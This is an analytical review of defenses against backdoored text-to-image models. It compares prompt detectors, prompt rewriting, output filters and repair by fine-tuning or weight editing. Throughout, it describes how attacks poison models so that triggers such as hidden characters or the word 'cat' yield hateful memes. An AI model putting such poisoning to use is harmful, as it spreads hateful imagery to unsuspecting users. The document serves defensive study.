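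The detailed test caught 85.8% of prompts containing the secret characters from *Rickrolling the Artist*. It also caught 95.0% of those with triggers from VillanDiffusion, an attack that fine-tunes the denoiser. The paper reports precision, the share of flagged prompts that really contained a trigger, instead of a false-alarm rate. If each test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the test set did overall, then

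false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

where recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector caught. This gives about 3% for the models attacked with *Rickrolling the Artist* and 23% for those attacked with VillanDiffusion. For the simpler test, the estimates are 8% and 49%.

Even a 3% false-positive rate produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In a million prompts of which 100 are affected, the detector would catch about 86 and wrongly flag about 30,000, so only one alert in 350 would be real. An owner couldn't reasonably block every flagged prompt. If the detector responds to the attack at all, counting alerts by subject would work better, because a subject that raises an alert 86% of the time stands out from a background of 3%.

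The detailed test in *T2IShield* might miss a model poisoned to respond to the plain word "cat". The test caught 97% of the prompts containing the trigger "kitty", a word users do type, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 11%. But *T2IShield* inserted its triggers into existing prompts, where the trigger competed with whatever else the prompt described. In "a photo of a cat", the cat is the only subject. A normal model devotes most of the picture to the cat, and a poisoned model might devote the same area to a meme. The attention maps could then look much the same in both models. This is an inference, since the paper didn't test an attack that changes an ordinary subject's meaning.

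Assimilation also doesn't occur with every backdoor. Chew (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found no assimilation in an attack based on Textual Inversion, which gives a word or phrase a new learned embedding. Like the meme attack, that attack changes what a phrase means.

### The closest tests to a plain "cat"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, tested several detectors on *EvilEdit*, the attack that can tie "beautiful cat" to another object. They inserted the trigger into 500 prompts about cats and used 500 randomly chosen captions as clean prompts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

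*T2IShield*'s two tests scored 36.3% and 45.0%. NaviT2I, which hides one word at a time and measures how much the denoiser's early activity changes, scored 70.8%. The researchers' own detector, SET, reached 83.4%.

SET deliberately disturbs the model instead of only observing it. Cross-attention normally combines a matrix of scores S, which says how relevant each word is to each region, with a matrix of values V:

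R = softmax(S) V

The softmax function turns the scores S into shares that add up to 1. SET multiplies S by factors between 0.2 and 20, which spreads the model's attention more evenly or concentrates it, and measures how much R changes. It learns the usual pattern of changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags prompts that depart from it.

Despite its high AUROC, SET classified only 65.1% of the *EvilEdit* prompts correctly. On a balanced test, this means the detection rate is 30.2 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. For example, if SET wrongly flagged 10% of clean prompts, it would catch about 40% of the triggered ones.

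SET also seems fragile. Its average AUROC over five attacks was 95.1% with the chosen settings, but fell to 61.8% with 800 clean prompts and 44.5% with 1,200. A method that had found a stable difference between clean and triggered prompts shouldn't fail when given 200 more clean prompts. An owner who doesn't know the attack couldn't tell which settings would work.

A newer detector, NDDL, did much better on the same attack, with an AUROC of 98.6% in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). However, the older detectors also scored far higher in that paper than in the tests by Li, Li and colleagues. The table also includes results from Chen and colleagues, who built the backdoor that responds to a described scene and ran the same detectors on *EvilEdit* for comparison. UFID, the third detector in the table, generates images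 from variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the images are unusually alike.

| Detector | AUROC, SET paper | AUROC, NDDL paper | Triggered prompts caught, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T2IShield* | 36.3% and 45.0% | 85.8% | 35.2% and 10.8% |
| NaviT2I | 70.8% | 95.5% | 22.2% |
| UFID | 49.0% | 62.2% | 37.0% |

The last column uses a different measure, but a detector with an AUROC of 95.5% would normally catch far more than 22% of the triggered prompts at a reasonable threshold. The teams used different prompts and somewhat different models, and those choices evidently affect the results a great deal. A high score from one paper is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on an owner's model, even against a known attack.

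Chen and colleagues also ran these detectors on an unmodified model, where the detectors flagged between 5.4% and 18.7% of the prompts. When the trigger was an ordinary scene description, the detectors caught between 2.0% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. NaviT2I, for example, flagged 12.0% of the triggered prompts and 9.8% of the prompts on the unmodified model, so its alerts were little evidence of an attack.

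### Learning how denoising normally proceeds

NDDL learns how the model normally moves from one denoising step to the next and flags prompts whose denoising departs from this pattern, rather than looking for a particular sign of an attack.

At every step t, the method records the cross-attention weights, the latent image and the denoiser's noise estimate. It condenses them into a list of numbers, r_t, which describes such things as how widely the attention is spread and how quickly the latent image is changing. A small network G then learns from clean prompts to predict the next list:

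r̂_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t)

For a new prompt, the error at each step is

E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where d is the length of the list. The method averages the error over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in an average over the whole process. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for clean prompts, it flags any prompt whose score exceeds μ + mσ. The owner chooses m, and a higher value gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

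Li, Liu and colleagues tested NDDL on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but the accuracy limits how high it can be. At 98.5% accuracy, the detector made 30 errors in 2,000 prompts, so it wrongly flagged at most 30 of the 1,000 clean ones, or 3%. Against a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer, its accuracy was 91.2%, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 17.6%.

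NDDL's accuracy against one attack was 99.0% when it used attention data, the latent image and the noise estimate together. Accuracy was 63.5% with attention data alone, and lower still with only the latent image or only the noise estimate. This may explain why NDDL outperformed detectors that rely on attention alone.

All the triggers in these tests were additions to a prompt, such as an invisible character, a short sentence or the word "beautiful" before "cat". None was a plain subject like "cat", and there are two reasons to doubt that NDDL would detect an attack that used one.

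One weakness of NDDL is that the owner has to learn what is normal from the suspect model itself. Cats are a popular subject, so a set of supposedly clean prompts will probably include some about cats. If the model answers those prompts with memes, NDDL learns to treat the memes as normal. The detector that looks for altered code has the same weakness. This is less of a problem for a rare subject. If one prompt in 10,000 is affected, a reference set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no affected prompts.

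The other reason applies to rare subjects too. NDDL checks whether the steps that produce an image are unusual, so it can miss a harmful image produced by normal steps. A model that has learned to draw a caricature for "kippah" may go through much the same steps as it does for any other cartoon. The paper's theory guarantees a large error only if the attack disturbs the normal transitions by much more than the network's usual prediction error. Researchers could easily test whether retraining a word causes such a disturbance with Wu and colleagues' method.

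NDDL can also search for the trigger word. It replaces each word in turn with a word of little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks whether the score falls. It correctly identified every trigger word in 98.5% of prompts with a multi-word trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole sentence as the trigger. *T2IShield* instead splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half, and keeps the half that still produces a similar picture, repeating this until one token remains. For "a photo of a cat", that search would presumably end at "cat" whether or not the model was poisoned, so the result wouldn't help detect tampering.

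### Rewriting the prompt

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) works without a detection step. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, to rewrite every prompt before the image generator receives it. The new prompt should produce a similar picture, but the text encoder should represent its meaning differently. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". Ordinary synonyms often fail because the attack affects them too.

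The rewritten prompt also contains extra details. In cross-attention, each image region divides a fixed total of attention among the prompt's words. If it divided attention equally, extending a prompt from five words to twenty would cut each word's share from 20% to 5%. Real attention isn't equal, but this dilution may explain why some triggers lose their effect in longer prompts.

The table shows the attack success rate with and without PEPPER, measured by using CLIP to evaluate the images. The short prompts contain little besides the trigger, and the long ones are everyday captions with the trigger added.

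| Trigger | Short, undefended | Short, PEPPER | Long, undefended | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret characters (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | 100% | 0% | 50% and 67% | 0% |
| "Beautiful car" (Textual Inversion) | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| "Beautiful cat" (*EvilEdit*) | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| "Latte coffee" (VillanDiffusion) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |

PEPPER works very well against secret characters, probably because the language model doesn't copy them into the new prompt. Its success against "beautiful cat" in long prompts is weak evidence that it works, since that attack already rarely worked there without PEPPER. It did little or nothing against "latte coffee", an everyday phrase tied to a change in the denoiser.

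This last result suggests that PEPPER may work poorly for the plain word "cat", which Chew and colleagues didn't test. Another reason for doubt is that Wu and colleagues found the strongest side effects in prompts whose pictures resemble those of the targeted prompt, which are the kind of prompts PEPPER looks for. A description of a silky feline on a windowsill might therefore still produce the meme. A clean picture in the attacker's training set could make the rewritten prompt safe, but only by luck.

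Because PEPPER rewrites every prompt and flags none, it has no false-alarm rate, but it makes normal images less accurate. In the long-prompt tests with secret characters, the FID rose from 23.38 to 31.76. For the short "beautiful cat" prompts it rose from 21.60 to 50.38, although Chew and colleagues attribute most of this second increase to changes in style. The loss would be greater for some subjects. A kippah could turn into a small round cap, which might avoid the caricature but would also remove the religious meaning the user wanted.

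PEPPER needs no access to the model's weights, so the customer of an online service could use it, alone or with UFID. On short prompts, the combination reduced every attack's success rate to zero when GPT-4o judged the images, but the rate for "beautiful cat" was still 30% when measured with CLIP. PEPPER doesn't repair the model, and a successful prompt rewrite may leave the owner unaware that the model is poisoned.

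### Checking the finished image

An output filter examines the generated image, so it doesn't matter whether the attack used a secret character or the plain word "cat". Wu and colleagues recommend comparing each image's features with those of known hateful memes, using a model that handles both images and text. They also suggest training a classifier on such memes. They didn't test either filter.

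Their measurements suggest that a similarity filter could work against a known meme if its threshold were set carefully. Images from their poisoned cat prompts were about 80% similar to the Happy Merchant on average. But on the same scale, the unmodified model's cats and trucks were about 60% similar to each other, so a fairly high score doesn't prove that an image contains the meme. An owner would have to measure the filter's errors on the service's own images. At a million images a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean reviewing about 1,000 harmless images to find up to 100 harmful ones. That is far more manageable than 30,000 alerts from a prompt detector.

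A filter could also check whether the image shows what the user asked for. The BLIP classification that Wu and colleagues used to measure the attack could do this without recognising the meme. If the prompt is "a photo of a cat" and the model generates a cartoon man, the image fails the check because it doesn't show a cat.

This check would be weaker against the most harmful attacks. A caricature of a Jewish man might fit "a photo of a kippah" well enough to pass, and Pepe the Frog is a reasonable match for "a cartoon frog". The check would also flag many ordinary mistakes, since image generators often leave out part of the prompt.

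Any filter based on a list can miss new symbols. Wu and colleagues mention the inverted red triangle as a recent example, and they advise owners to add such symbols to the comparison list and the classifier's training data as they appear. Updating the list is quick, but retraining the classifier takes longer. Simple symbols are difficult to filter even once they are listed. An inverted red triangle is also a road sign, so blocking the shape would also block many harmless images.

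User reports can reveal a symbol that is on nobody's list. If 100 people a day received a harmful image and 1% of them reported it, the owner would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report within three days, after about 300 harmful images. With only one harmful image a day, reaching the same probability would take about 300 days. The same number of people are harmed before the first report in both cases, so reports can limit the damage but can't prevent it.

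A report of a harmful image is most useful if the service has stored the prompt, the starting noise and the version of the model. The owner can then reproduce the image, try related prompts and compare the results with those of a trusted model. However, an employee who doesn't recognize a harmful meme may dismiss the report because the image looks like an odd cartoon.

### Repairing a poisoned model

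Further training on unrelated pictures doesn't reliably remove the attack. Wu and colleagues took a model that produced the Happy Merchant caricature for "a photo of a cat" and fine-tuned it on 10 pictures of a cartoon car with matching captions. The model learned to draw the car, but its images for the cat prompt were still more than 75% similar to the caricature, compared with 80.93% in their earlier test of the same attack.

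This result isn't surprising, because the loss covered only the cartoon car, which has low similarity to cats. The test used only one meme and 10 pictures, and longer training on varied pictures might do more. But Chen and colleagues found that their scene-based backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on a clean dataset, whether they retrained all the weights or only an adapter.

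Pruning, which removes a share of a model's weights, was also tested as a defense. Removing 30% of the weights left the attack working 97% of the time. Removing half stopped the attack completely but made the model's images much worse, roughly doubling the FID (where lower is better) from 23.83 to 47.53.

Retraining should work much better once the owner knows which prompt is affected. Wu and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, fine-tuning on the reported prompt with correct pictures, which puts cats back into the average the denoiser learns for that caption. The best evidence for this repair is that Zhai and colleagues quickly removed their patch backdoor by training on normal pictures whose captions contained the trigger. A few dozen cat pictures might be enough, given how few memes the attack required, but that is a guess.

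The owner should also include related subjects in the training data. Otherwise, the repair could have side effects, such as making dogs look like cats. A trusted copy of the original model can generate suitable pictures. Afterwards, the owner needs to test other wordings and longer prompts, because a repair that works for "a photo of a cat" might not work for every description of a cat.

Editing the weights is an alternative for triggers that users don't need, such as a secret character. *T2IShield* used a method called ReFACT to change the text encoder so that a known trigger had the same effect as an empty prompt. Across 16 triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 1%, and each edit took about a minute. The edit completely stopped the attack that used "coffee" as its trigger, but the researchers compared the repaired images with images from prompts without the trigger,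 so they didn't check whether the model could still draw coffee. Erasing "cat" in the same way would remove the meme but also stop the model from drawing cats when asked.

Until a repair is ready, the owner can send the affected prompts to a trusted model or block them, although blocking would most affect the community the attacker targeted. The model may contain other backdoors, so replacing it with a trusted one, where possible, is safer than repairing it prompt by prompt.
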